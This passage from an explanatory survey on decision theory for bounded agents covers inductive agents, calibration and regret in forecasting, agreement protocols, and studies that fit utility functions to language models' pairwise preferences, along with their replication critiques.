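- *No overestimation.* In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- *Coverage.* If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent has to keep testing it by following its recommendation. The hypothesis's record on these tests, which is the total of the rewards minus the promises, has to fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

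An agent may therefore keep rejecting a hypothesis that predicts a higher reward only if the actual reward keeps falling short of the prediction in tests. The conditions apply to whatever set of hypotheses the builder chooses, such as all programs that run within a certain time.

### A sure 0.6 against a digit of pi

Suppose one option pays the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1, and the other pays 0.6 for certain. Under standard decision theory, the agent should compute the digit and take the first option if it is 1. For an agent that can't compute the digit, the sensible choice is clearly the 0.6.

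Oesterheld and colleagues get this answer for an agent that faces a series of such choices. For example, one option in round t could pay the binary digit of pi at position 2ᵗ, and the other could pay 0.6.

1. The hypothesis "take the 0.6 and expect 0.6" always keeps its promise, so its record never falls below 0. By the coverage condition, the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate is therefore at least 0.6.
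2. Since the agent doesn't overestimate, its average reward must also be at least 0.6 in the long run.
3. If the agent cannot predict the digits, betting on them earns 0.5 on average. An agent that does so in a fraction f of the rounds averages 0.6 − 0.1f, so f has to shrink to zero.

The hypothesis "take the digit and expect 1" predicts a higher reward than the agent's estimate in every round, so the agent can never stop testing it. But the tests can become rare. If the agent tests it in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it makes 1,000 tests in the first million rounds. Each test earns about 0.1 less than taking the 0.6, so the loss over those million rounds averages about 0.0001 per round.

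If the reward for the sure option were only 0.4, the agent would learn to bet on the digit. Tests of the hypothesis "take the digit and expect 0.49" would yield, on average, 0.01 more than the expected 0.49, so the agent couldn't keep rejecting it. The argument assumes that the agent can't predict the digits. Oesterheld and colleagues don't know of any proof of this.

Promises prevent unfair comparisons between hypotheses. Suppose the agent chooses between sure payoffs of 0.3 and 0.4 in odd rounds, and between 0.7 and 0.9 in even rounds. If it tests "take the larger" only in odd rounds and "take the smaller" only in even rounds, the first averages 0.4 and the second 0.7, so the worse policy looks better. With promises, "take the larger" can promise 0.4 in odd rounds and 0.9 in even rounds. Its rewards always match its promises, so the agent has to learn to do as well.

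### An option that pays only if the agent refuses it

A remote digit of pi is too hard to compute, but even an agent with unlimited computing power would fail at some decisions. Suppose option A pays 0.5, and option B pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, chooses A, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an agent always takes the best option and is certain of every logical truth, including what its own program will output. If the program chooses A, the agent knows that B is worth 1 and takes B. If the program chooses B, the agent knows that B is worth 0 and takes A. Both cases are contradictory, so no such agent exists.

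A bounded rational inductive agent that faces this problem repeatedly learns to take A. The hypothesis "take A and expect 0.5" always predicts the reward correctly, so the agent has to average at least 0.5. The agent gets 0 whenever it takes B, so it must take A in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. The hypothesis "take B and expect 1" predicts a higher reward, but the agent gets 0 every time it tests it.

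One might object that B would have paid 1 in every round when the agent took A. Much of learning theory judges an agent by its regret, which counts such missed rewards, and no deterministic agent can avoid high regret here. An agent can keep its regret low if it can randomize in a way the environment can't foresee. But Oesterheld and colleagues don't think rationality should require randomizing, and they give an example in which low regret is the wrong aim. Let p be the probability that the agent takes option X. X pays 0.25 + p/2, and option Y pays p/4 more than X.

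| Agent's policy | Expected reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always take X | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Always take Y | 0.25 | 0 |

An agent that always takes Y has no regrets because it has made both options nearly worthless.

### What the conditions guarantee

The argument about the sure 0.6 generalizes. If in each round the agent can quickly identify an option and compute a minimum amount that option will pay, its long-run average reward is at least the average of those minimums. A robot that can always keep a schedule worth 0.6 by refusing to trade will therefore average at least 0.6 in the long run. It may still occasionally lose to a money pump while testing a hypothesis, but too rarely to affect that average.

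Similarly, if one option's payoffs look random to the agent, it learns to earn at least their mean. Payoffs look random in this sense if no method within the agent's computational limits can pick out in advance a series of rounds in which the average payoff differs from the mean. The same holds for real lotteries whose means are quick to compute. If all the options are such lotteries, the agent ends up doing as well on average as if it always chose the one with the highest expected reward. In this setting, an agent can learn to maximize expected utility without anyone assuming that its preferences satisfy the axioms.

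This defence of expected utility is limited, because the environment supplies the rewards as numbers on a single scale. A robot that can't determine how many school parcels are worth one hospital parcel has no such number to learn from, so the theory doesn't help it compare them.

The results for games are less definite. Suppose two of these agents repeatedly play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each earns 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 1 and its partner 0. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a *folk theorem*, game theorists' term for a result that allows a wide range of outcomes. Each agent must average at least 0.3, which it can secure by always defecting. For any pattern of play that gives each agent more than 0.3 on average, including constant cooperation, there are agents that satisfy both conditions and settle arbitrarily close to that pattern.

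The proof shows how cooperation can survive. Suppose both agents usually cooperate and estimate their reward at 0.6. The hypothesis "defect and expect 1" predicts a higher reward, so each agent has to test it. But they coordinate their tests so that each tests defection only when the other is also defecting. The hypothesis then earns 0.3 per test and its record falls by 0.7, although defecting would have paid 1 in an ordinary round. The coverage condition allows this because it doesn't require tests in typical rounds. Two agents from different builders might schedule their tests differently and end up defecting nearly all the time, yet they would be equally rational under the theory.

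### Building the agent with an auction

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by running an auction among the hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis breaks even if its recommendations earn the rewards it promises, and runs out of money if they earn less.

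Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round, so that none is permanently excluded. In one version, hypothesis number i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, but the allowances of all hypotheses together add up to about 24 over the first million rounds. The agent's total overestimation can't exceed this sum, so it averages at most 0.000024 per round over those rounds.

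The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers. If they had as much time as the agent, one of them could compute the agent's choice in each round, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test that hypothesis, so it would violate the coverage condition. But the agent's extra time can grow as slowly as the builder likes.

Even so, learning can be extremely slow. Suppose the robot repeatedly chooses between a sure 0.5 and a sure 0.6. The first hypothesis on its list is "take the 0.5 and expect 0.5", and the first one to recommend the 0.6 is number ten. The first hypothesis soon has enough money to bid 0.5 in every round. Hypothesis ten can't outbid it until its own accumulated allowance passes 0.5, so the robot would keep taking the smaller amount for about 3 × 10²¹ rounds, or about 90,000 years at a billion decisions a second.

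If the allowance shrinks with the square root of n instead of with n, the wait is only about 660 rounds, but the limit on total overestimation in the first million rounds rises from 24 to about 3,300. Both robots satisfy the theory's two conditions. Because those conditions concern only the long run, they give a builder no basis for choosing between the robots, and the theory can't guide a single decision. Oesterheld and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't determine the odds at which to bet on an unproved conjecture.

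The agent is also short-sighted by design, because it learns to maximize its reward in the present round regardless of the effect on later rounds. Suppose the delivery robot can either skip charging its battery and get a reward of 0.6 now but only 0.1 in the next round, or charge and get 0.5 in both rounds. A bounded rational inductive agent that learns the immediate reward from each choice will skip charging and average 0.35 instead of 0.5.

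## A forecaster that is calibrated but has no prior: regret and calibration in place of coherence

Logical inductors and bounded rational inductive agents learn eventually, but a builder can't tell from either theory how long that will take. An older line of research, which began with weather forecasting, offers targets that a machine can meet on a schedule. These targets concern the machine's record rather than how well its probabilities fit together. One target is calibration. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain, it rains about 30 percent of the time. A forecaster can be calibrated without a *prior*, a set of starting probabilities for everything that might happen.

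### A coherent forecaster has to trust itself

Philip Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a coherent forecaster is certain it will be calibrated. His forecaster starts with a prior over all possible sequences of weather, and each evening it states the probability of rain tomorrow given everything that has happened so far. An inspector can use any rule to pick test days, but must decide whether to include each day before seeing its weather. If the inspector never stops picking days, the forecaster gives probability 1 to the difference between its average forecast and the frequency of rain on those days shrinking to zero. Under its own prior, the expected error each day is zero whatever came before, so the errors average out over time, like winnings in a fair game.

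Dawid thought that this result damaged the theory of coherence. Suppose the delivery robot predicts a median delay each day, and over 1,000 days the actual delay exceeds the median 800 times. The robot should obviously raise its predictions. But a coherent robot gave each day's delay a probability of exactly one half of exceeding the median, whatever had happened before. By its own probabilities, it has seen a run of luck with a chance of less than one in 10⁸⁰. Its forecasts already account for past errors through its prior, so any further correction would be incoherent. Dawid concluded that people should treat their own probabilities like a statistical program, which they use while it works and replace when its record is poor.

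In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane replied that coherence had never guaranteed much. Someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no even-numbered day is coherent. Kadane also thought nobody could actually state a complete prior, since it would have to cover the effect of every future discovery in meteorology.

Dawid left open whether some prior could be calibrated on every possible sequence. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that none can. Given any prior, Oakes lets the weather depend on the forecast. If the forecast x is at most one half, it rains with probability x + ½, and otherwise with probability 1 − x. No forecast then matches the frequency of rain on the days it is issued. For example, it rains on 80 percent of the days with a forecast of 30 percent and on 30 percent of the days with a forecast of 70 percent.

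In a reply published the same year, Dawid gave a simpler sequence, in which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50 percent. Every deterministic forecaster fails on this sequence, with or without a prior. Traffic, unlike weather, responds to forecasts. If the robot's depot publishes a low chance of a jam on the bridge, drivers may go there and cause one.

### Calibration by tossing coins

In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) treat forecasting as a game against Nature, which may know the forecaster's program and its whole history. If the forecaster can't randomize, Nature can choose a sequence on which it is miscalibrated. But a forecaster that can randomize can be as close to calibrated as it likes on any sequence, provided Nature chooses each day's weather without seeing that day's coin toss.

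In a later survey, Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, measure the error after t days by

C = Σ(p) (ρ(p) − p)² × n(p)/t,

where n(p) is the number of days with forecast p, and ρ(p) is the fraction of them on which it rained. On Dawid's sequence, every deterministic forecaster scores at least 0.25. The survey proves that a randomizing forecaster can do much better:

1. Allow only the forecasts 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1, and fix a large number of days.
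2. Suppose Nature had to announce its strategy first, including the odds of any coins it tosses. The forecaster could then work out each day's chance of rain and round it to the nearest allowed forecast. Its expected error would be at most about 1/k.
3. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it makes no difference in such a game who announces a strategy first, provided that both sides can randomize. So the forecaster has a randomized strategy that does equally well against anything Nature does.

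This proof doesn't provide a usable program. With eleven allowed forecasts and only ten days, the forecaster has 11¹⁰²³ deterministic strategies to mix, a number with more than 1,000 digits. Later algorithms need only a running total for each allowed forecast. Each total sums the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for dry) minus the forecast over the days with that forecast, so a positive total means it rained more often than forecast.

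The total for a forecast of 0 is never negative, and the total for a forecast of 1 is never positive. So either some forecast has a total of zero, and the algorithm uses it, or there are two neighbouring forecasts where the lower has a positive total and the higher a negative one. Suppose the total is 3 for a forecast of 0.5 and −1 for 0.6. The algorithm picks 0.5 with probability ¼ and 0.6 with probability ¾. Rain would move the first total further from zero and the second closer to it, and a dry day would do the reverse. With these odds, the expected effects on the sum of the squared totals nearly cancel, whether or not it rains.

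Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, prove that for calibration to within a fixed margin, the fastest the error can shrink in general is at the rate 1/√T, where T is the number of days. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many days.

### What a calibrated forecaster may not know

A calibrated forecaster can be nearly useless. The average squared error of a set of forecasts is the sum of the calibration error C and a *refinement* error, which measures how mixed the outcomes are among days with the same forecast. Suppose dry and rainy days alternate forever:

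| Forecasts | Calibration error | Refinement error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 before dry days, 0.9 before rainy days | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

The forecaster in the first row is perfectly calibrated, but the other one is more useful for planning a picnic. An inspector could expose the first forecaster by requiring calibration on odd and even days separately. But if the weather keeps repeating dry, dry, rain, rain, a constant forecast of 0.5 passes that check too. The inspector then has to look at days that follow two dry ones. Foster and Vohra report that a randomizing forecaster can eventually pass every such check that a computer could carry out. To do so, it has to learn the patterns those checks detect, much as logical inductors do. Vovk and Glenn Shafer proved a similar result in which the checks are betting strategies, and the forecasts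 fail a check if the strategy makes the bettor infinitely rich.

Passing a test is still poor evidence of expertise. The economist Alvaro Sandroni studied tests that end after a fixed number of days and nearly always pass a forecaster who knows the true chances. He showed that for any such test, someone who knows the test but nothing about the weather can pass just as reliably by randomizing their forecasts in a suitable way.

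*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) describes how to gain calibration without losing knowledge. The simplest method takes an existing forecaster and replaces each forecast, such as 0.1, with the frequency of rain on the past days that had the same forecast. On alternating weather, this soon turns the forecasts in the second row of the table into 0 and 1. Dawid showed that this kind of correction is incoherent.

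### The multiplicative-weights algorithm

The robot has to choose routes as well as forecast jams, and the corresponding standard for choices is low *regret*. External regret is how much more the best single rule in a fixed list would have earned than the agent did over the same rounds. The *multiplicative-weights algorithm* keeps external regret low on any sequence of outcomes.

Suppose the robot has N rules for choosing a route, such as "take the bridge before noon", and faces T deliveries. A rule's loss on a delivery is 1 if following it would have made the parcel late and 0 otherwise. More generally, a loss can be any number from 0 to 1.

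1. Give every rule a weight of 1.
2. For each delivery, pick a rule at random, in proportion to its weight, and follow it.
3. Afterwards, find out what each rule would have lost, and multiply its weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small positive number.
4. Repeat from step 2.

The proof follows the total weight. In each round, its logarithm falls by at least η times the robot's expected loss, minus η²/8. The total starts at N and can't fall below the weight of the best rule alone, which is e^(−ηL*) if that rule loses L* altogether. If L is the robot's expected total loss, it follows that

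L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The bound is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), where it equals √((T/2) ln N). With 10 rules and 10,000 deliveries, η is about 0.043 and the bound is about 107, or 0.011 per delivery. If the best rule would have been late 2,000 times, the robot's expected number of late deliveries is at most 2,107. With a million rules, the bound rises only to 263, but the robot must update a million weights after every delivery. If the robot learns only how its own route turned out, it needs a different algorithm that explores, and the bound is larger.

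Unlike the guarantees for logical inductors, this guarantee gives a builder a numerical bound for a finite run. It assumes nothing about how traffic behaves, and the weights on the rules aren't probabilities that those rules are correct.

### Swap regret

An agent can have no external regret and still make a systematic mistake. The table shows how often each route would have been on time over 100 days.

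| | Bridge | Ring road | Alley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 days when the robot took the bridge | 25 | 10 | 40 |
| 50 days when the robot took the ring road | 5 | 40 | 5 |

The robot was on time 25 + 40 = 65 times. Always taking the ring road would have made it on time 50 times, and the other fixed routes would have done worse, so the robot has no external regret. But if it had taken the alley whenever it took the bridge, it would have been on time 80 times. Its *swap regret*, the most it could have gained by consistently replacing each of its actions with another, is 15.

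*Full Swap Regret and Discretized Calibration* (Fishelson, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method for reducing swap regret, which Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour published in 2007. The robot runs a separate low-regret algorithm for each route, which recommends what to do when the robot would take that route. It then picks its routes with probabilities that stay the same when it follows those recommendations. Swap regret is harder to reduce than external regret. With n actions and T rounds, the best guarantee for external regret grows like √(T ln n), while this method's guarantee for swap regret grows roughly like √(nT).

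### Acting on calibrated forecasts

An agent can also avoid swap regret by trusting calibrated forecasts. In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a forecaster who predicts a 20 percent chance of rain on half of all days and an 80 percent chance on the rest. Someone who carries an umbrella only on the 80 percent days makes the right choice 80 percent of the time. If they swapped either action for the other, they would be wrong on most of the days when they made the swap.

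If it rains on a fraction p of the days with forecast p, the action with the highest expected utility at probability p is also the action that would have yielded the most utility over those days. Conversely, if it rains on 40 percent of the days with a 20 percent forecast, anyone who should carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is above 30 percent will regret trusting the forecasts. So forecasts are calibrated exactly when no one who acts on them has swap regret, whatever their utilities. If the forecasts differ from the observed frequencies by 0.03 on average, and utilities lie between 0 and 1, swap regret is at most 0.06 per round.

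Calibrated forecasts produce low swap regret, and an algorithm for low swap regret can also produce calibrated forecasts. This is because, as Fishelson and colleagues show, calibration error is exactly the swap regret of a forecaster whose loss is the squared error of each forecast.

In 1997, Foster and Vohra showed that if every player in a game makes calibrated forecasts of the others' moves and responds optimally, their play approaches the set of *correlated equilibria*. In a correlated equilibrium, the players behave as if a mediator privately advised each of them, and none could gain by ignoring the advice. Economists had usually explained such outcomes by assuming that the players share a prior.

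The agent still maximizes expected utility under each forecast. As with bounded rational inductive agents, this is justified by its record rather than by axioms.

### Forecasting only what a decision needs

Full calibration requires a very large number of records when the forecaster predicts many quantities at once. Suppose the robot forecasts the chance of a jam on each of 20 streets, to one decimal place. There are about 7 × 10²⁰ possible lists of forecasts, and the robot must keep a separate record for each list to be fully calibrated.

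*Decision calibration*, which Shengjia Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2021, requires forecasts to be right on average only within each group of occasions when they lead to the same action. With three routes, the robot needs 20 averages for each of three groups of days, or 60 in all. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if every such average error is at most ε, an agent with |A| actions has swap regret of at most 2L|A|ε per round, where L measures how sensitive its utility is to the outcomes. For the robot, with L = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.06.

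These results usually assume that utility is linear in the quantities the robot forecasts. Total travel time is linear in the delays on each street, but whether the parcel misses a deadline isn't. The builder can add quantities to the forecast until utility is linear in them, but the number of quantities, m, may be huge. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the robot always takes the action that looks best, the number of examples needed to check decision calibration grows at least as fast as √m. If the robot instead chooses at random, with probabilities that fall exponentially with the predicted loss, the number doesn't depend on m. Ortega and Braun derived the same form of rule for an agent with an information penalty.

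Decision calibration requires the forecaster to know who will use the forecasts, which a public weather service doesn't know. Robert Kleinberg and colleagues proposed *U-calibration* for such forecasters in 2023. Forecasts are U-calibrated if anyone who best-responds to them has low external regret, whatever their utilities within a fixed range. This is weaker than calibration, since it allows swap regret, but a forecaster can achieve it faster. Total regret over T forecasts can be kept to roughly √T, while Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant had proved that total calibration error must grow faster than that on some sequences. In 2024, Lunjia Hu and Yifan Wu showed that for yes-or-no events, a forecaster can also keep every user's swap regret close to √T.

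### Agreement without a common prior

The best evidence that calibration can stand in for Bayesian rationality comes from Aumann's agreement theorem, which seemed to depend on priors. Aumann proved in 1976 that if two Bayesians share a prior and each knows the other's current probability for an event, knows that the other knows, and so on, the two probabilities are equal. In 2005, Scott Aaronson bounded how long two Bayesians with a shared prior would have to talk before they nearly agreed.

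*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) derives Aaronson's bound from calibration alone. Each day, a doctor and a machine-learning model have different information about a patient and take turns predicting the outcome with a number between 0 and 1. They stop when two successive predictions are within ε of each other, and then they learn the outcome. The bound requires *conversation calibration*, which means that in each round, across the days when one party predicts v right after the other has predicted v′, the average outcome must be v.

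Suppose the doctor says 0.7 and the model answers 0.5. Over all the days with this pair of predictions in that round, the average outcome is 0.5, so the model's average squared error is lower than the doctor's by (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04. In the same way, every answer that differs from the previous one by more than ε reduces the error by more than ε² on average. If this happens on at least a fraction δ of days, the overall error falls by at least δε² per round. The error starts at no more than 1 and can't go below 0, so this can continue for at most 1/(δε²) rounds.

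Agreement within 0.1 on 90 percent of days takes at most 1,000 rounds in the worst case, which is more than any doctor would complete. If the two parties only name the treatment they think best, and stop when each rates the other's choice as nearly as good as its own, the bound falls to 100 rounds. With five treatments, each party in that case has to be right on average only within 25 groups of days for each round.

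Collina and colleagues show how to turn any predictive model into a partner that approximately satisfies conversation calibration. They can't do the same for the doctor, so they have to assume the doctor is calibrated. This assumption is much weaker than the one it replaces, since a Bayesian with a correct prior satisfies it automatically. For such a Bayesian, their bounds apply to a single conversation. Without a prior, the bounds hold only for most days over a long period and guarantee nothing about any particular patient.

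The parties can agree without pooling what they know. Suppose Alice and Bob each see the toss of a different fair coin, and the event occurs if the two coins differ. Both say 0.5, so they agree at once, although together they could be certain. Perfect Bayesians would do the same, so this doesn't count against the substitution. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Globus-Harris and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which such conversations do as well as the best model in a given class that sees both parties' information. These conditions again need no prior.

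### Checking a finite record

A builder who relies on calibration has to be able to test it. Suppose a forecaster predicts the probability of rain on 1,000 days, using so many decimal places that no prediction occurs twice. Each prediction can then be checked against only one day, on which it either rained or didn't. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would appear badly wrong, because in hindsight replacing each prediction with that day's outcome would have been more accurate.

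Bairaktari and colleagues use this example to show that no measure of calibration error can both limit the swap regret of everyone who best-responds exactly and approach zero as a calibrated forecaster's record grows.

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by limiting which corrections count. For example, if a correction isn't allowed to reverse the order of two forecasts, estimating the possible gain is tractable. But this restriction ignores some real mistakes, such as when it rains more often on days given a 40 percent chance of rain than on days given a 60 percent chance.

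Bairaktari and colleagues allow every correction and change how the agent responds. The agent rounds each forecast before acting on it, so many days share the same rounded value. With a million forecasts, a simple version uses about 100 rounded values, and its testing error shrinks like T^(−1/3), where T is the number of forecasts. Their own measure comes close to the best possible rate. This guarantee is available to an agent that rounds, but not to one that maximizes expected utility exactly.

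### Where calibration and regret fall short

A calibrated forecaster's choices need not fit any fixed prior and utility function. The randomizing forecaster may give 0.5 or 0.6 on the same evidence, depending on a coin toss. A coherent agent wouldn't change its probability of rain because of a toss it considers irrelevant.

A bettor can sometimes exploit this. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if it rains. Before the toss, the robot prices the ticket at 0.55, and it will change the price to 0.5 on heads and 0.6 on tails. The bettor sells the robot one ticket for 0.55, with the sale void on tails, and buys another from it for 0.55, with the sale void on heads. After heads, the bettor buys back the first ticket for 0.5. After tails, the bettor sells back the second for 0.6. The robot loses 0.05 either way. It can protect itself by quoting no prices until it has tossed the coin, so the problem arises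 only for a machine that trades both before and after it randomizes.

Some forms of calibration are also intractable. A deterministic forecaster can be calibrated even on Dawid's sequence if the test treats nearby forecasts, such as 0.49 and 0.51, as almost the same. But in 2012, Elad Hazan and Sham Kakade proved that achieving this *weak calibration* is computationally hard when there are many possible outcomes. Players who used such forecasts could reach an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains much by changing strategy alone. A fast forecaster would therefore give a fast way of finding these equilibria, which most specialists doubt exists. The problem doesn't arise for yes-or-no events.

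A regret guarantee is only as good as the alternatives it compares the agent against. If the best of the robot's ten rules is late on 4,000 of 10,000 deliveries, the robot may be late on 4,107 of them and still meet its bound. The guarantee also requires losses to be numbers on a single scale, as the rewards of bounded rational inductive agents are.

A more serious problem is that ordinary regret holds the rest of the world fixed. Suppose a robot plays 1,000 rounds of the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma (0.7 each if both cooperate, 0.3 each if both defect, 1 for a lone defector) with a partner that cooperates at first and then copies the robot's previous move. If the robot always defects, it earns 1 + 999 × 0.3 = 300.7. Defecting is the best response to its partner's actual move in every round, so the robot has no external or swap regret. But if it had always cooperated, its partner would have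 too, and the robot would have earned 700.

The missing 399.3 is what Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari called *policy regret* in 2012. It compares what the agent earned with what another policy would have earned if the world had responded to that policy instead. If the partner remembers only a fixed number of moves, an agent can drive its average policy regret to zero by trying each policy for long stretches. If rewards can depend on the full history, no algorithm can guarantee this, because the first move might determine all later rewards. A coherent agent with a prior over how its partner responds can take these effects into account before it moves. Whether it then cooperates depends on the prior, and coherence doesn't guarantee a good prior, as the dogmatic version of AIXI showed.

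## A language model whose choices fit a utility function: summary or mechanism?

Calibration and regret measure a machine's performance, whether or not it has a utility function. Developers train language models to predict text and give helpful answers without writing a utility function into them, yet the choices of some models fit one closely. A representation theorem guarantees that such a function exists whenever preferences satisfy the axioms, but it doesn't show whether the function describes anything the machine computes.

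### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and asked each model which state of the world it would prefer. The model had to reply with only the letter. They presented each pair in both orders and usually asked each question ten times.

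The answers varied, so the researchers fitted a *random-utility model*. It treats the utility of each outcome o as a fresh draw, for every question, from a bell curve with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o). The language model picks whichever outcome has the higher draw, so

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve draw falls below z. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model picks the better outcome 84 percent of the time. A computer searches for the means and variances that best fit some of the answers, and the researchers then check how well these predict the majority answer on pairs they held out.

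The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately as models grew. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of triples had cyclic preferences, compared with 25 percent for random choices. Mazeika and colleagues also compared the utility of a lottery, inferred from the model's choices about it, with the average utility of its outcomes, and the gap was smaller in larger models. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time. Some of the utilities were alarming, such as those of OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

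### How forced choice builds in completeness

If a model may answer only "A" or "B", its answers can't show a preferential gap. It must choose from every pair, so completeness holds by design. Mazeika and colleagues therefore used decisiveness as a proxy for completeness, measuring how reliably a model picked the same outcome when they varied the question.

Some models picked the same letter even when the two outcomes were swapped. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. When the amount was $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when it was $1,000, it chose the car in both. Mazeika and colleagues interpreted the repeated "A" as an expression of indifference. They averaged over the two orders, which turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and found that utility functions then fit much better.

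But the answers could equally come from a gap. In the small-improvement test, an experimenter would look for two sums of money, one clearly better than the other, that both produce the repeated "A" against the car. Suppose $2,000 and $4,000 do. The random-utility model can still fit these answers well by treating the gap as noise and giving the car a very wide spread. If the means for $2,000, the car and $4,000 are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the standard deviations are 0.3, 3 and 0.3, the random-utility model predicts that $4,000 is chosen over $2,000 99 percent of the time, $4,000 over the car only 57 percent of the time, and $2,000 over the car 43 percent of the time.

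*Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that when models could answer "equal preference" or "depends", the share of neutral answers about stated preferences ranged from 48.2 to 100 percent across 24 models. This shows how much a forced choice can hide, but it doesn't directly measure gaps in preferences, because "depends" may mean only that the question left out something important. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that the main findings of Mazeika and colleagues about how a model values different groups do not replicate when the model may choose indifference.

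Khan and colleagues also put survey questions about values to five leading models and changed only the format, by reversing the order of the answers or asking for a number instead of words. The models' answers often shifted by more than human answers to the same survey typically differ between countries. Mazeika and colleagues had run similar checks on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, and found that fitted utilities correlated strongly across languages, phrasings and labels. Both results can be right, because averaging over many comparisons can give a stable ranking even if a change of format alters many single answers, and a user who asks once gets only a single answer.

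### One ordering or several?

A good average fit can also hide disagreements that no single ranking explains. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people a runaway car might hit. They used 50 items for each task and repeated every comparison with different wordings and in both orders.

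Their test relies on a condition called *strong stochastic transitivity*. If a model chooses A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 80 percent of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80 percent of the time. A single ranking with independent noise of the same kind for every item always satisfies this condition. In nearly every case, the models violated it by more than such noise could explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and order fixed.

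This doesn't quite refute the model of Mazeika and colleagues, which lets the noise differ between outcomes. If outcomes A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 3, 0.1 and 0.1, then A beats B 63 percent of the time, B beats C almost always, and A beats C only 75 percent of the time, even though the means give a single ranking. Majority cycles are harder to reconcile with that model, because in it the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues give an example from GPT-OSS 20B, which usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

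Chawla and colleagues propose that each of a language model's answers draws on one of several consistent rankings. If a third of the answers follow A, B, C, a third follow B, C, A, and a third follow C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. Using several rankings often predicted held-out answers better than using one. In the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. They suggest that language models absorb conflicting values from their many human sources. But OLMo 3 7B needed almost five rankings for city populations, which have only one correct order, so some of the rankings may come from inconsistent guessing.

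Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether fitted preferences extend to new cases. They took 100 of the outcomes from "Utility Engineering" and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each. If a model prefers a better version to a worse one, it should choose the better version over any third statement at least as often as it chooses the worse one over that statement.

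Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5 percent of cases showed no drop in win rate from one version to the next. Yet when the models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one 97.3 percent of the time. The version's position also predicted held-out choices well, so a utility function could look successful despite the drops. Reasoning before answering raised the share of cases without a drop from 41.3 to 58.6 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 25.3 to 58.2 percent for its smallest variant, but lowered it for GLM-4.5.

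The test is strict, because a fall from ten wins to nine counts as a failure. The lowest score, 10.1 percent, belongs to a GLM-4.5 model without the usual training after pretraining. Its win rates nevertheless lay closer to a steadily rising curve than those of nearly all the other models. The researchers read these rates from the model's internal probabilities, so even a tiny dip could count as a failure. A model that wins all 20 comparisons at every level passes, because ties are allowed. The 59.5 percent figure is therefore good evidence that perfect consistency is rare, but it does not reliably show how far models fall short.

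### Testing the axioms one by one

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence separately. Across several model families and sizes, models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't. Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, chose a gamble over a sure sum almost exactly when the gamble's expected winnings were larger. When prompted to show even mild fear, the same model never gambled.

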